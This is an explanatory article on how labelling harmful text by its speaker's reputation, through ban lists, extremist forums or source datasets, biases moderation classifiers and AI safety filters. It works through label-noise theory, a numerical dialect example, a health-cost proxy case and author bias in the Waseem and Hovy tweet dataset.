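# Labelling harmful content by who said it: how speaker reputation biases moderation and safety filters

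## What it means to label text by its speaker

Content moderation is the work of finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. On large platforms, a text classifier, which is a program that sorts texts into categories, first scores each post for hate speech, harassment or some other harm. The platform then removes the highest-scoring posts, hides them or sends them to a human reviewer. AI developers use the same kind of program as a safety filter, which screens the data a model learns from, the prompts its users type or the answers it returns. Nearly all these classifiers learn from thousands of texts that people have collected and labelled, usually as "harmful" or "harmless", and they pick up whatever patterns in the wording go with each label.

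A source label is based on who produced the text or where it appeared, so nobody has to read the text to assign it. Assigning a content label requires judging the text itself against a definition of harm.

Suppose a platform bans an account for racist abuse, and one of the account's old posts reads "Good morning, hope everyone slept well." Another account, in good standing, posts that immigrants are vermin. A person applying a definition of hate speech would mark only the second post harmful, while a rule based on the ban list would mark only the greeting harmful.

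Both posts are realistic. Alatawi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting White Supremacist Hate Speech using Domain Specific Word Embedding*, gathered about a million tweets from white supremacist accounts and hashtags, and note that these include everyday tweets such as "good morning". Accounts in good standing also routinely post abuse. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, audited one day of Twitter in September 2022 and found that five months later the platform had suspended only 8.4% of the users who had posted hate speech. For Wikipedia, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, estimate that 17.9% of personal attacks led to a warning or a block within a week. Almost 80% of the attacks came from users who made fewer than five in the year studied, so a list of known offenders would cover only a small part of the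 problem.

A source label rests on the speaker's reputation, a standing judgement about an account, community, publisher or organisation. The plainest examples are bans and strikes (violations that platforms count against an account). *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2016), a study of Wikipedia's debates over deleting articles, treated every post within a set time before its author's block as disruptive, although Wikipedia does not tie a block to any particular contribution. Forum membership can also determine the label. *A Web of Hate* (Saleem, Dillon and colleagues, 2017) took all the comments in certain subreddits (topic forums on Reddit) as examples of hateful speech. *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language* (Yoder, Diab and colleagues, 2023) combined posts from extremist forums with tweets from organisations that the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil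 rights group, lists as hate groups. Builders of news classifiers often give each article its publisher's rating.

For AI safety filters, the source is often a dataset. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a prompt filter trained to treat 13,000 prompts from a collection of attempted attacks on Anthropic's models as harmful, and 13,000 from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, as harmless. The filter in *SafeThinker* (2026) learned from 6,000 prompts from two general instruction sets and 4,950 from a curated collection of harmful queries. The more carefully the compilers chose each item, the closer such labels are to content labels. But datasets have recognisable styles. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a simple classifier reading a language model's internal features identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

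All of these are proxy labels, which stand in for the quantity one wants to predict. A user's complaint about a post is also a proxy, but it is about the post itself.

### Four uses of the speaker

Someone building a filter can use knowledge of the speaker to choose which texts to annotate, to label them, to give the model an input besides the text, or to interpret ambiguous text. These uses carry different risks, but papers often don't distinguish between them.

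The data behind a well-known contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, show why it matters whether a speaker's record is used to find comments or to label them. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, mention that the makers of the data added posts by blocked users. The contest data extend the Wikipedia collection of Wulczyn and colleagues, who had found that only about 1% of randomly chosen comments contained a personal attack. To get more examples, they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around each block. At least ten crowd workers then judged every comment, so this was not labelling by reputation, though it could easily be mistaken for it. By majority vote, 16.9% of the 78,126 comments from blocked users were attacks, against 0.9% of the 37,611 random ones. Sampling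 from blocked users therefore raised the share of attacks almost nineteenfold, but labelling all their comments as attacks would have been wrong about five times in six.

de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, used the forum Stormfront in the same way. They sampled posts from 22 of its sub-forums, split them into sentences and had annotators judge each sentence. Only 11.29% counted as hate speech and 86.09% did not. One of their examples of the harmless class is a request for downloads of National Socialist speeches and music. They think it safe to assume that the writer belongs to a hateful community, but the sentence attacks nobody, so it gets the harmless label.

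With the subreddits, the source does supply the label, and the definition of harm itself shifts from content to source. Saleem and colleagues first define hateful speech as speech that expresses hatred of people for their group identity, which is a test of content. Later they define it as the discourse of communities that identify themselves as hateful towards a target. Under the second definition, a source label cannot be wrong, and even a remark about the weather in r/FatPeopleHate is hateful speech. Yoder and colleagues combine selection by content with labelling by source. They dropped posts of ten words or fewer and used software to sort the rest into thirty topics. One of them read twenty posts from each topic, and they kept the six topics that looked most ideological. Every post that remained after this filtering and later sampling went into training as "white supremacist". This is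 weak supervision, in which a rule assigns labels in bulk instead of a person assigning them one at a time.

Using the speaker as a model input is a separate decision from labelling by speaker, since a builder can have people judge every text and still give the model the author's identity. Wiegand and colleagues name two studies that used the speaker as an input, both tested only on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, where one author wrote nearly all the racist posts. Wulczyn and colleagues kept authors' histories out of their model because they wanted it to work outside Wikipedia and wanted editors and researchers to be able to probe it by typing in sentences.

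Interpreting a text is arguably the hardest use of speaker information to avoid. Alatawi and colleagues examined the tweets that divided their annotators and concluded that some could not be settled without the writer's whole profile. One example was a tweet about immigration rates that might be a statistical point or incitement. De Gibert and colleagues let annotators call up earlier posts in a thread, and the annotators did so for 22.7% of the hateful sentences and 8% of the others. Still, a profile is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) point out that it is difficult to establish intent from a person's other messages because intent changes over time.

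Their review also shows how speaker identity can influence a dataset even when the labels apply to posts. Of the 63 public datasets they examined, 62 label each post and only one labels users, but many of the compilers gathered posts from chosen communities or individuals. If most of the harmful examples come from a few writers, a classifier can learn to recognise those writers even though people judged every post.

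### Why builders use source labels

Harmful text is rare. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) estimates that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. Tonneau and colleagues used a much larger representative sample and a narrower category, and found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, people must read about 345,000 tweets to find a thousand hateful ones. In the 63 training sets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, however, abuse made up 36.7% of the content on average. Almost every dataset builder raises the share of abuse in some way.

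The usual alternative to labelling text by its speaker is to use a list of offensive words, which has its own faults. Saleem and colleagues compared the most characteristic words of subreddits that attack a group with those of subreddits that support it. For r/FatPeopleHate and the weight-loss forum r/loseit, 76% of the combined vocabulary appeared on both lists. Searching for terms from that vocabulary would return posts by the targets of the abuse as well as by the abusers. A word list also misses abuse that contains no slur.

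Labelling text by reading it takes time and money, and the amount depends on who reads. Founta and colleagues started from a rate of five cents for ten tweets. At that price, five judgements on each of 80,000 tweets would cost about $2,000, which is not prohibitive. Trained annotators cost more. Tonneau and colleagues hired 36 of them, at $5 to $24 an hour, to produce 1.6 million labels for 540,000 tweets. At 100 tweets an hour, the speed they assume for moderators in a later simulation, that work would take 16,000 hours. Saleem and colleagues, however, got more than 1.5 million comments from r/FatPeopleHate alone, and used the source of the comments as their label.

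Annotators also disagree with each other. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means that annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 means that they always agree. Alatawi and colleagues had three annotators sort tweets into explicit white supremacism, implicit white supremacism, other hate and neutral, and their agreement was 0.07. Merging the four categories into two raised it only to 0.11. Yoder and colleagues cite this result as a reason to rely on where posts appeared instead of labelling each one.

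The argument has some force for ideology. Whether a writer believes in white supremacy is partly a fact about the writer. A short tweet may contain too little evidence to settle it, and membership of a dedicated forum adds some. The argument is weaker for attacks and insults. De Gibert and colleagues wrote their guidelines together, asked only whether a sentence from Stormfront was a deliberate attack on a group because of its identity, and reached a kappa of about 0.6. When annotators agree poorly, it may be better to try a narrower question before labelling by speaker.

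### How a classifier learns and how builders score it

Wulczyn and colleagues' simplest classifiers count the words or short runs of letters in a comment, multiply each count by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a score between 0 and 1. In training, the program compares its score for each example with the label, which is its only information about what counts as harm, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. Newer classifiers start from a language model with far more weights, but they are trained in much the same way.

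A model can do well on its own training examples by memorising them, so builders hold some data back. Wulczyn and colleagues randomly split their comments into training, development and test sets in the ratio 3:1:1, using the development set to choose between versions of the model and the test set for a final check. This procedure assumes that future posts will resemble the collected ones. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed studies that used cross-dataset evaluation, testing a model on a dataset other than the one it learned from. Scores usually fell, often steeply, and the review concludes that the usual tests had severely overestimated how well the models work.

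The builder turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold and flagging everything above it. The table shows the Wikipedia classifier's results at the threshold its builders chose. The counts are calculated from their reported rates for 100,000 comments, 900 of which are attacks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 567 | 333 | 900 |
| Not an attack | 333 | 98,767 | 99,100 |

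- **Precision** is the share of flagged comments that really are attacks: 567 of 900, or 0.63.
- **Recall**, also called the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the classifier flags. Here it is 567 of 900 again, because the builders chose the threshold at which the two kinds of error balance.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags: 333 of 99,100, or 0.0034.
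- **The F1 score** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.63 here. It punishes imbalance: a precision of 0.9 with a recall of 0.1 gives 0.18.
- **Macro F1** averages the F1 scores of the classes. The harmless class scores 0.997, so macro F1 is 0.81.

Accuracy is of little use as a measure when harm is this rare. This classifier labels 99.3% of comments correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would get 99.1% right. Moving the threshold reduces either missed harm or false flags and increases the other. When Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, on their representative tweets, it caught most of the hate only by also flagging many tweets that were not hateful.

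ROC AUC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best Wikipedia model reached 0.966 on the development set, but more than a third of its flags in the table are wrong. This is possible because precision, unlike ROC AUC, depends on how common harmful text is. On a test set that was half attacks, the same true and false positive rates would give a precision above 99%. Yoder and colleagues report ROC AUC because the share of white supremacist posts in their three main test sets ranges from 1.8% to 55%.

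All of these measures assume the labels are correct. The labels behind the table come from the votes of ten people per comment. If they had come from Wikipedia's block log, the same calculations would have measured how well the model distinguishes blocked users from everyone else, and a high score would have looked like success at finding attacks. Yoder and colleagues saw this risk in their own data, where a model could score well by distinguishing 4chan from Reddit, so they tested their classifier on posts that people had judged individually.

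## How a label about the speaker becomes an error about the text

A classifier trained on source labels estimates how likely a text is to have come from a flagged source, such as a banned account or an extremist forum, but its builder wants to know how likely the text is to be harmful. Under one condition, which human writing seldom meets, the first estimate ranks texts as well as the second would, even if most of the texts labelled "harmful" are harmless.

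### When source labels still rank texts by harm

Let x be a text. Let Y be 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let S be 1 if its source is flagged and 0 otherwise. With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the trained score approaches P(S=1|x), the probability that a text with this wording comes from a flagged source. Every text is either harmful or harmless, so this probability has two parts:

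P(S=1|x) = P(S=1|Y=1, x) × P(Y=1|x) + P(S=1|Y=0, x) × P(Y=0|x)

Now assume that S is independent of x given Y. This means that among harmless texts the wording gives no clue to the source, and among harmful texts it gives none either. Flagged accounts' harmless posts would have to cover the same topics as everyone else's, in the same style and the same proportions. The text x then drops out of two of the factors. One becomes r1 = P(S=1|Y=1), the share of harmful texts that come from flagged sources. The other becomes r0 = P(S=1|Y=0), the share of harmless texts that do. Since P(Y=0|x) is 1 − P(Y=1|x), the equation simplifies to:

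P(S=1|x) = r0 + (r1 − r0) × P(Y=1|x)

This is a straight line that slopes upward whenever r1 is larger than r0, so sorting texts by score also sorts them by probability of harm. A builder who knows r0 and r1 can convert the scores into probabilities of harm. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a more general version in which both rates can vary from text to text.

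Particle physicists have used the same result. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, wanted to tell whether a spray of particles started from a quark or a gluon. Nobody can label the individual sprays in real collision data, but physicists can assemble two collections, one richer in quarks than the other. They prove that the best classifier for telling the collections apart is also the best for telling quarks from gluons, even when the proportions in each collection are unknown. Bonnet-Guerrini and Petersen (2026), in *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry*, extend the idea to more than two classes and list differing "sources" among the ways to obtain such collections.

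A ban list also divides posts into two collections, one with a higher proportion of harmful posts. But the physicists' proof requires the collections to differ only in their proportions of each type, so that quark sprays look the same in both. This independence assumption is reasonable for quarks, but people who get banned have favourite subjects, slang and catchphrases that also appear in their harmless posts.

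### A worked example

Suppose flagged accounts write 10,000 posts, 20% of them harmful, and all other accounts write 90,000, 1% of them harmful. The numbers are invented, but the rates are close to those Wulczyn and colleagues found for blocked users' comments and random comments on Wikipedia.

Flagged accounts then write 2,000 harmful posts and 8,000 harmless ones, and the others write 900 and 89,100. Used as a harm label, the source has a precision of 20% (2,000 of 10,000) and a recall of 69% (2,000 of 2,900). The recall is also r1, and r0 is 8.2% (8,000 of 97,100). If the independence assumption held, a plainly harmless post would score 0.08, a plainly harmful one would score 0.69, and all other posts would fall in between in the right order, even though four in five of the posts labelled harmful are harmless.

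The example also includes a dialect that appears in 40% of posts from flagged accounts and 10% of posts from other accounts, whether or not the posts are harmful. The dialect stands for any habit of style or topic that is more common among flagged writers.

| | From flagged accounts | From other accounts | Share from flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in the dialect | 3,200 | 8,910 | 26.4% |
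| Harmless, not in the dialect | 4,800 | 80,190 | 5.6% |
| Harmful, in the dialect | 800 | 90 | 89.9% |
| Harmful, not in the dialect | 1,200 | 810 | 59.7% |

The last column gives the scores of an ideal model that recognises both harm and the dialect without error. A harmless post in the dialect scores nearly five times as high as any other harmless post. In the equation, the constants r0 and r1 become r0(x) and r1(x), which depend on the wording. If a text has no chance of being harmful, the second term is zero and the score is r0(x), the rate at which harmless texts worded like it come from flagged accounts.

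Both harmful rows still score above both harmless rows, so the ranking is correct as long as the model can always recognise harm. It breaks down for uncertain cases. If the wording of a post outside the dialect leaves a probability p that it is harmful, the post scores 0.056 + 0.541p. That reaches 0.264, the score of a harmless dialect post, only when p is about 0.38. Any post outside the dialect with a smaller chance of harm ranks below a dialect post with no chance of harm. A moderator working down the list would read thousands of greetings and recipes in the dialect before reaching a post outside it with a one-in-three chance of being a threat. If the platform set its threshold at 0.25, the filter would flag all 12,110 harmless dialect posts and none of the other plainly harmless ones.

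Even a model trained on correct content labels could use the dialect as evidence when a post's wording is ambiguous, because 6.8% of dialect posts in this population are harmful, against 2.3% of the rest. The rates differ because flagged accounts use the dialect more. But that model would give a plainly harmless post a score near zero in either variety, which the source-trained model does not do.

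Testing on more source labels would hide the problem. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give a formula for the ROC AUC that a classifier gets when the test labels are wrong in this way:

AUC on source labels = (1 − α − β) × AUC on true labels + (α + β) ÷ 2

Here α, the share of harmless texts in the flagged group, is 0.80, and β, the share of harmful texts in the other group, is 0.01. On held-out source labels, a perfect harm detector, with a true AUC of 1, would get an AUC of only 0.595, while a program that detected only the dialect would get 0.65. A builder who compared the two on those labels would choose the dialect detector.

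A model that used both signals would do better still on the source labels, with an AUC of 0.71. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) examines this problem for arrests, which courts' risk tools use as a proxy for crime. In its simulations, giving the model data on whether someone lived in a heavily policed neighbourhood always improved its predictions of arrest, but made its predictions of crime worse when neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour. Police record more of the offences committed in such places, so a resident with a given arrest record has probably offended less than someone elsewhere with the same record. Similarly, in the worked example, adding the dialect to a model that already detects harm raises the average squared gap between its scores and the truth by about 55%.

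### Harmful posts by reputable speakers

Source labels also produce the opposite error. The other accounts in the example wrote 900 harmful posts, 31% of all harmful ones, and all 900 are labelled harmless for training. This error is more common outside the dialect, where 40% of harmful posts are labelled harmless, compared with 10% inside it. A threat in the dialect therefore scores 0.90, while an equally plain threat outside it scores 0.60.

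The gap can be much wider if reputable speakers write a different kind of harmful post. Suppose that 500 of those 900 posts argue, in measured prose with statistics, that some ethnic group should lose its rights, and that flagged accounts write only 50 posts of this kind. Flagged accounts then write 50 of the 550 such posts, so these posts score 0.09, far below the 0.26 of a harmless dialect post. This time the ranking is wrong even if the model recognises the harm perfectly. To catch these posts, the platform would have to lower its threshold so far that it also flagged everything in the dialect.

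Real ban lists may miss more than the example assumes. Tonneau and colleagues found an 8.4% suspension rate on Twitter. That rate is for users rather than posts, so it doesn't measure r1 directly, but it is far below 69%.

### Source labels as label noise

Label noise refers to training labels that differ from the true ones. A large body of theory classifies it by what the chance of an error depends on, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Under symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Under class-conditional noise, harmful and harmless texts have different error rates, but each rate is constant within its class. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) analyse this case in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. Under instance-dependent noise, the error rate also varies with the text itself.

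The straight-line equation describes class-conditional noise. In the example, the labels are wrong for 8.2% of harmless posts (r0) and 31% of harmful ones (1 − r1). With dialect included, the noise is instance-dependent, because the labels are wrong for 26.4% of harmless posts in the dialect and 5.6% of those outside it.

Some results for instance-dependent noise are encouraging, but they rest on conditions that source labels are unlikely to meet. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove that the best yes-or-no decision stays the same if, for any given text, the chance of an error is below one half and does not depend on whether the text is harmful. The example fails the second condition, because 26.4% of harmless dialect posts have the wrong label, compared with only 10.1% of harmful ones. Menon and colleagues also prove that the ranking of texts stays the same under several conditions, mainly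 that errors become more common the closer a text is to the borderline. They consider this reasonable for human annotators, who make more mistakes on hard cases. It doesn't fit a ban list, which labels every post from a banned account as harmful, whether the post is "good morning" or a borderline joke.

Theory also covers labels that belong to a group of items. In multiple-instance learning, a group counts as positive if at least one of its items is positive. Bans work in roughly the same way, since one bad post is enough to ban an account. If bans followed this rule exactly, the only errors would be harmless posts labelled harmful because their accounts were banned. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) calls this one-sided noise and notes its connection with multiple-instance learning. The example doesn't fit that model either, because it includes 900 harmful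 posts by unflagged accounts.

An experiment on news articles suggests that the type of labelling error can matter more than the number of errors. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to sort articles by topic. When they replaced 70% of the labels in an English dataset with random wrong ones, accuracy on correctly labelled articles fell by only about 10%. They also trained it on a Hausa dataset labelled by a simple rule, which, for example, assigned the topic "Africa" to any text that named an African country or capital. About half of those labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with correct labels.

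Random errors probably stood out because they have no pattern, so the model learned the correct labels first and fitted the wrong ones badly. Rule-made errors follow the wording, so the model fitted right and wrong labels at similar rates. On the rule-labelled data, four standard methods for handling noise improved on plain training by less than 1.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the Hausa set had only 2,045 training examples and differed from the English one in language and topics as well as noise. Source labels resemble rule-made ones because a writer's habits recur from post to post.

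### Why more data does not help

More data reduces random error in the model's estimate of P(S=1|x). In a sample of 1,000 posts from the example, about 121 would be harmless dialect posts, and the estimate of the share from flagged accounts would be 26.4%, give or take 8 percentage points. With ten million posts, the margin would shrink to less than a tenth of a point. But the model would still be estimating how often such posts come from flagged accounts, and the probability that they are harmful would still be zero.

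Two platforms could have identical posts and identical ban lists but different rules. One forbids only attacks on groups, while the other also forbids praise of extremist leaders. If each post is labelled by whether its speaker is banned, both platforms have the same training set, so the same training method produces the same model. That model cannot be right for both platforms, whatever the method and however many posts there are, because the data contains no information about which definition of harm applies.

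Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove a limit of this kind. Suppose that on a share ε of texts the noisy labels carry little or no usable signal, for instance because the more likely label is the wrong one. With two classes, for every training method there is some problem of this kind on which its expected error exceeds the best achievable by at least ε/2, however much data there is. They also show that ordinary training, which treats the noisy labels as correct, comes close to this limit, so a cleverer algorithm can't do much better on the same labels in the worst case. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reach a similar result and conclude that a learner needs either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

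Both results describe worst cases, so a particular ban list may do less damage. They also count errors over all texts, which can make the problem look small when harm is rare. In the example, the 550 measured posts are 0.55% of all posts but 19% of the harmful ones.

Extra data can make things worse if it helps the model recognise the writer's group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a test with medical images in which a random 25% of one group's ill patients were labelled "healthy". When a model could not easily tell a patient's group from the image (AUC below 0.9), the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The model learned what illness looked like from the correctly labelled group and applied it to both. As the groups became easier to tell apart, accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias,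 and Proxies* (2025) found the same pattern in tables of personal data. Biased labels led to more unequal treatment when other columns revealed group membership, and removing those columns could reduce the effect. A dialect is harder to remove than a column because it is spread through the words the classifier has to read.

### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

The best-documented case of a biased proxy comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year, because insurers record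 costs and sicker people usually cost more. Its inputs did not include race.

The researchers compared its scores with the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

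A check against the training label would have missed this bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the program predicted costs about equally well for both. The bias arose because cost reflected need differently in the two groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, and to differences in how doctors and Black patients interact. The proxy, cost, therefore depended on who the patient was even when the true quantity, need, was the same. This resembles the way harm by reputable speakers is missed, since real cases in one group went into training with labels that were too low.

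The hospital's data included diagnoses and laboratory results, so the researchers could measure need without relying on cost. They used the diagnoses to train new versions of the program on different labels, again without race as an input. Among the patients with the highest predicted risk, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

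## Hate speech classifiers that learn the author

The hospital program went wrong because its label was a proxy for something else. A text classifier can fail similarly, even when people have judged every text, if a few authors wrote most of the harmful examples. The best-known case is a set of tweets that Waseem and Hovy labelled as racist, sexist or neither for *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016). The dataset became one of the most widely used in hate speech research, and the Association for Computational Linguistics gave the paper a Test-of-Time Award in 2026.

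### Three accounts

Waseem and Hovy collected 136,052 tweets over two months. They searched for slurs and for terms that often accompany abuse, such as "MKR", the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose viewers posted sexist remarks about the female contestants. They also identified a few prolific users from these searches. They labelled 16,914 of the tweets using eleven criteria, and an outside annotator reviewed the labels, with a kappa of 0.84. Ten of the criteria concern the tweet itself. Under the eleventh, an ambiguous tweet on a relevant topic could count as offensive if the user's screen name was offensive, so the labels depended mainly on content but also slightly on who posted it.

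The paper reports that only nine users sent all 1,972 racist tweets, but not how many each one sent. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, found that one user with an anti-Islam handle had written 1,927 of the 1,942 racist tweets still online in May 2017. Two other users had written 2,284 of the 3,126 sexist ones. Klubička and Fernández concluded that racist tweets from so few people could not represent racism in general.

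Two papers from 2019 brought the problem to wider attention, with slightly different figures. Wiegand and colleagues attribute 99% of the racist tweets to one author, and *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) gives 96%. Waseem and Hovy had published only tweet IDs and labels, so each team had to download the tweets again, and fewer were available over time. Wiegand and colleagues had 16,165 tweets, while Arango and colleagues got 14,949 in late 2018.

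The smaller download probably explains part of the gap, though neither paper discusses it. It can't be the whole reason. Judging by the 2017 download, people other than the main author wrote at most 43 of the racist tweets in the original set, but their 4% share of the 1,851 in the later copy would be 74. The teams may also have matched tweets to users differently. By the time of *You Are What You Tweet* (Chaudhry and Lease, 2020), only six racist tweets were left to download, presumably because the main author's account had gone.

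Klubička and Fernández noticed that the annotators had marked tweets as hateful for quoting a hateful tweet, even when the person quoting it was objecting. About 30% of the hateful tweets contain "RT", which marks a retweet. The most prolific "sexist" author in Wiegand and colleagues' count, with 1,320 tweets, was called "Yes You're Sexist". That sounds more like someone exposing sexist remarks than making them. If so, a classifier that learned to recognise this author was learning to flag a critic of sexism.

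### How much of the score came from recognising users

Arango and colleagues tried to reproduce the two best published results on these tweets, an F1 score of 93% by Badjatiya and colleagues in 2017 and one of 94% by Agrawal and Awekar in 2018. They got almost the same scores by running the original code, but found that both teams had let test tweets influence the training. Badjatiya and colleagues had learned numerical representations of words from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar had put three copies of every hateful tweet into the data, to balance the classes, before splitting it. With 15% of the data set aside for testing, each hateful tweet had a 38% chance of appearing in both the training and test sets. When Arango and colleagues corrected these errors, macro F1 fell to 73.1 and 79.6.

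Neither error involved authorship. To see how well authorship alone could predict the labels, Arango and colleagues imagined a rule that ignores what tweets say. It labels everything by the most prolific racist author "racist", everything by the most prolific sexist author "sexist", and all other tweets "neither". They calculate that this rule would get an F1 score of 87%. Their counts imply F1 scores of about 98% on the racist tweets, 61% on the sexist ones and 92% on the rest. The average weighted by class size is 87%, and the macro F1 is about 84%. On either average, the rule scores higher than both corrected classifiers.

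They then split the data so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets, which is also a general way to check whether a classifier relies on who wrote a text. Macro F1 dropped to 43.9 and 34.9, and Agrawal and Awekar's method caught only 3.5% of the hateful tweets.

Some of that drop has other causes. Arango and colleagues made three such splits and put the main racist author in the training set each time, so nearly all the hateful test tweets were sexist. In two of the splits, hateful tweets also outnumbered harmless ones in the test set. The classifiers were therefore tested on a different mix of hate as well as on new writers. But when one person has written almost all the tweets in a class, no split can separate the effect of the author from the effect of the kind of hate.

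To reduce the influence of individual users, Arango and colleagues kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class and brought in more users by adding the hateful tweets from a dataset by Davidson and colleagues. The new dataset had 7,006 tweets, about half the original number. They then tested both classifiers, retrained on this dataset, on 9,000 tweets from SemEval 2019, a research contest, that were not in the training data.

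| Macro F1 | Badjatiya and colleagues' method | Agrawal and Awekar's method |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Errors corrected | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No user in both training and test sets | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Trained on the original tweets, tested on SemEval | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| Trained on the repaired set, tested on SemEval | 51.6 | 54.1 |

The first two rows are for three classes and the others for two, hateful or not.

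The modest gain in macro F1 is a better guide to what the repair achieved than the larger gain in F1 on the hateful SemEval tweets alone, which rose from 21.1 to 52.8 for one method and from 21.6 to 62.3 for the other. Arango and colleagues take this larger gain as further evidence that the distribution of users matters. However, both classifiers also became much more likely to flag any tweet, and their false positive rates rose from 4% to 58% for the first method and from 6.5% to 67.5% for the second. Since 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful, a program that flagged every tweet would score 59 on the same measure. The repair also changed more than the mix of users, because it raised the share of hateful training tweets and added tweets that Davidson and colleagues had found with a list of hateful words.

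### What a classifier can recognise in a writer

None of these classifiers was given the author's name, so they could only have learned to recognise authors from the text. Stylometry, the measurement of writing habits, shows that people use function words such as "the", "but" and "of" at fairly steady rates whatever they are writing about. People also have habits of spelling and punctuation, such as writing "u" for "you" or using three exclamation marks instead of one, and they return to the same subjects.

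*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) tested some of these cues separately. The researchers trained one small language model on each of eight authors, then measured how well each model predicted text left out of its training. Each author's own model always predicted that author's text best. Models trained on only function words, or only content words, still captured the author's style, though less well. Models trained on only the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech did poorly. A tweet contains much less evidence of style than a literary text, but a classifier trained on over a thousand tweets by one person has many chances to learn that person's habits.

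Waseem and Hovy's best classifier used sequences of up to four characters, which can capture both spelling and vocabulary. The sequences it most strongly associated with racism included "slam" and "isla", both from "Islam". Those it associated with sexism included "xist", from "sexist", and "kat", which matches the name of a contestant on the cooking show. They remarked that all the sequences associated with racism came from ordinary words. In this dataset, authors' usual topics seem to have mattered at least as much as their style.

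Wiegand and colleagues measured how topic words affect classifiers trained on Waseem and Hovy's dataset. The words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer", because the dataset contained many tweets about whether women should commentate on sport. A classifier trained on it flagged 70% of 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport, although at most 5% were abusive. Removing 25 topic words from the original data lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used to find tweets instead lowered it to 76.3.

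Author bias and topic bias overlap, but fixing one doesn't fix the other. A cap on tweets per user would limit the influence of the anti-Islam account but do little about the cooking show, which many viewers discussed. Deleting the word "Islam" would leave the author's spelling and phrasing in the data.

### Author profiles as an extra input

A builder can also give the classifier information about the author directly. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019), in *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, mapped who followed whom among 1,836 authors in the Waseem and Hovy data. They represented each author's position in this network as a list of numbers and added these numbers to a classifier that used sequences of characters. The F1 score, weighted by class size, rose from 83.81 to 87.57. They argue that people who post hate speech tend to form communities, so an author's connections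 can help classify an ambiguous tweet.

Wiegand and colleagues object that such gains may be specific to this dataset. If one person wrote virtually all the racist tweets, a classifier only has to recognize that person and label everyone else's tweets non-racist. Abuse outside the dataset comes from far more people, so they expect author information to be less useful there. The hypothetical two-user rule supports their objection because it scores 87% on the same kind of average, almost as high as Mishra and colleagues' best system.

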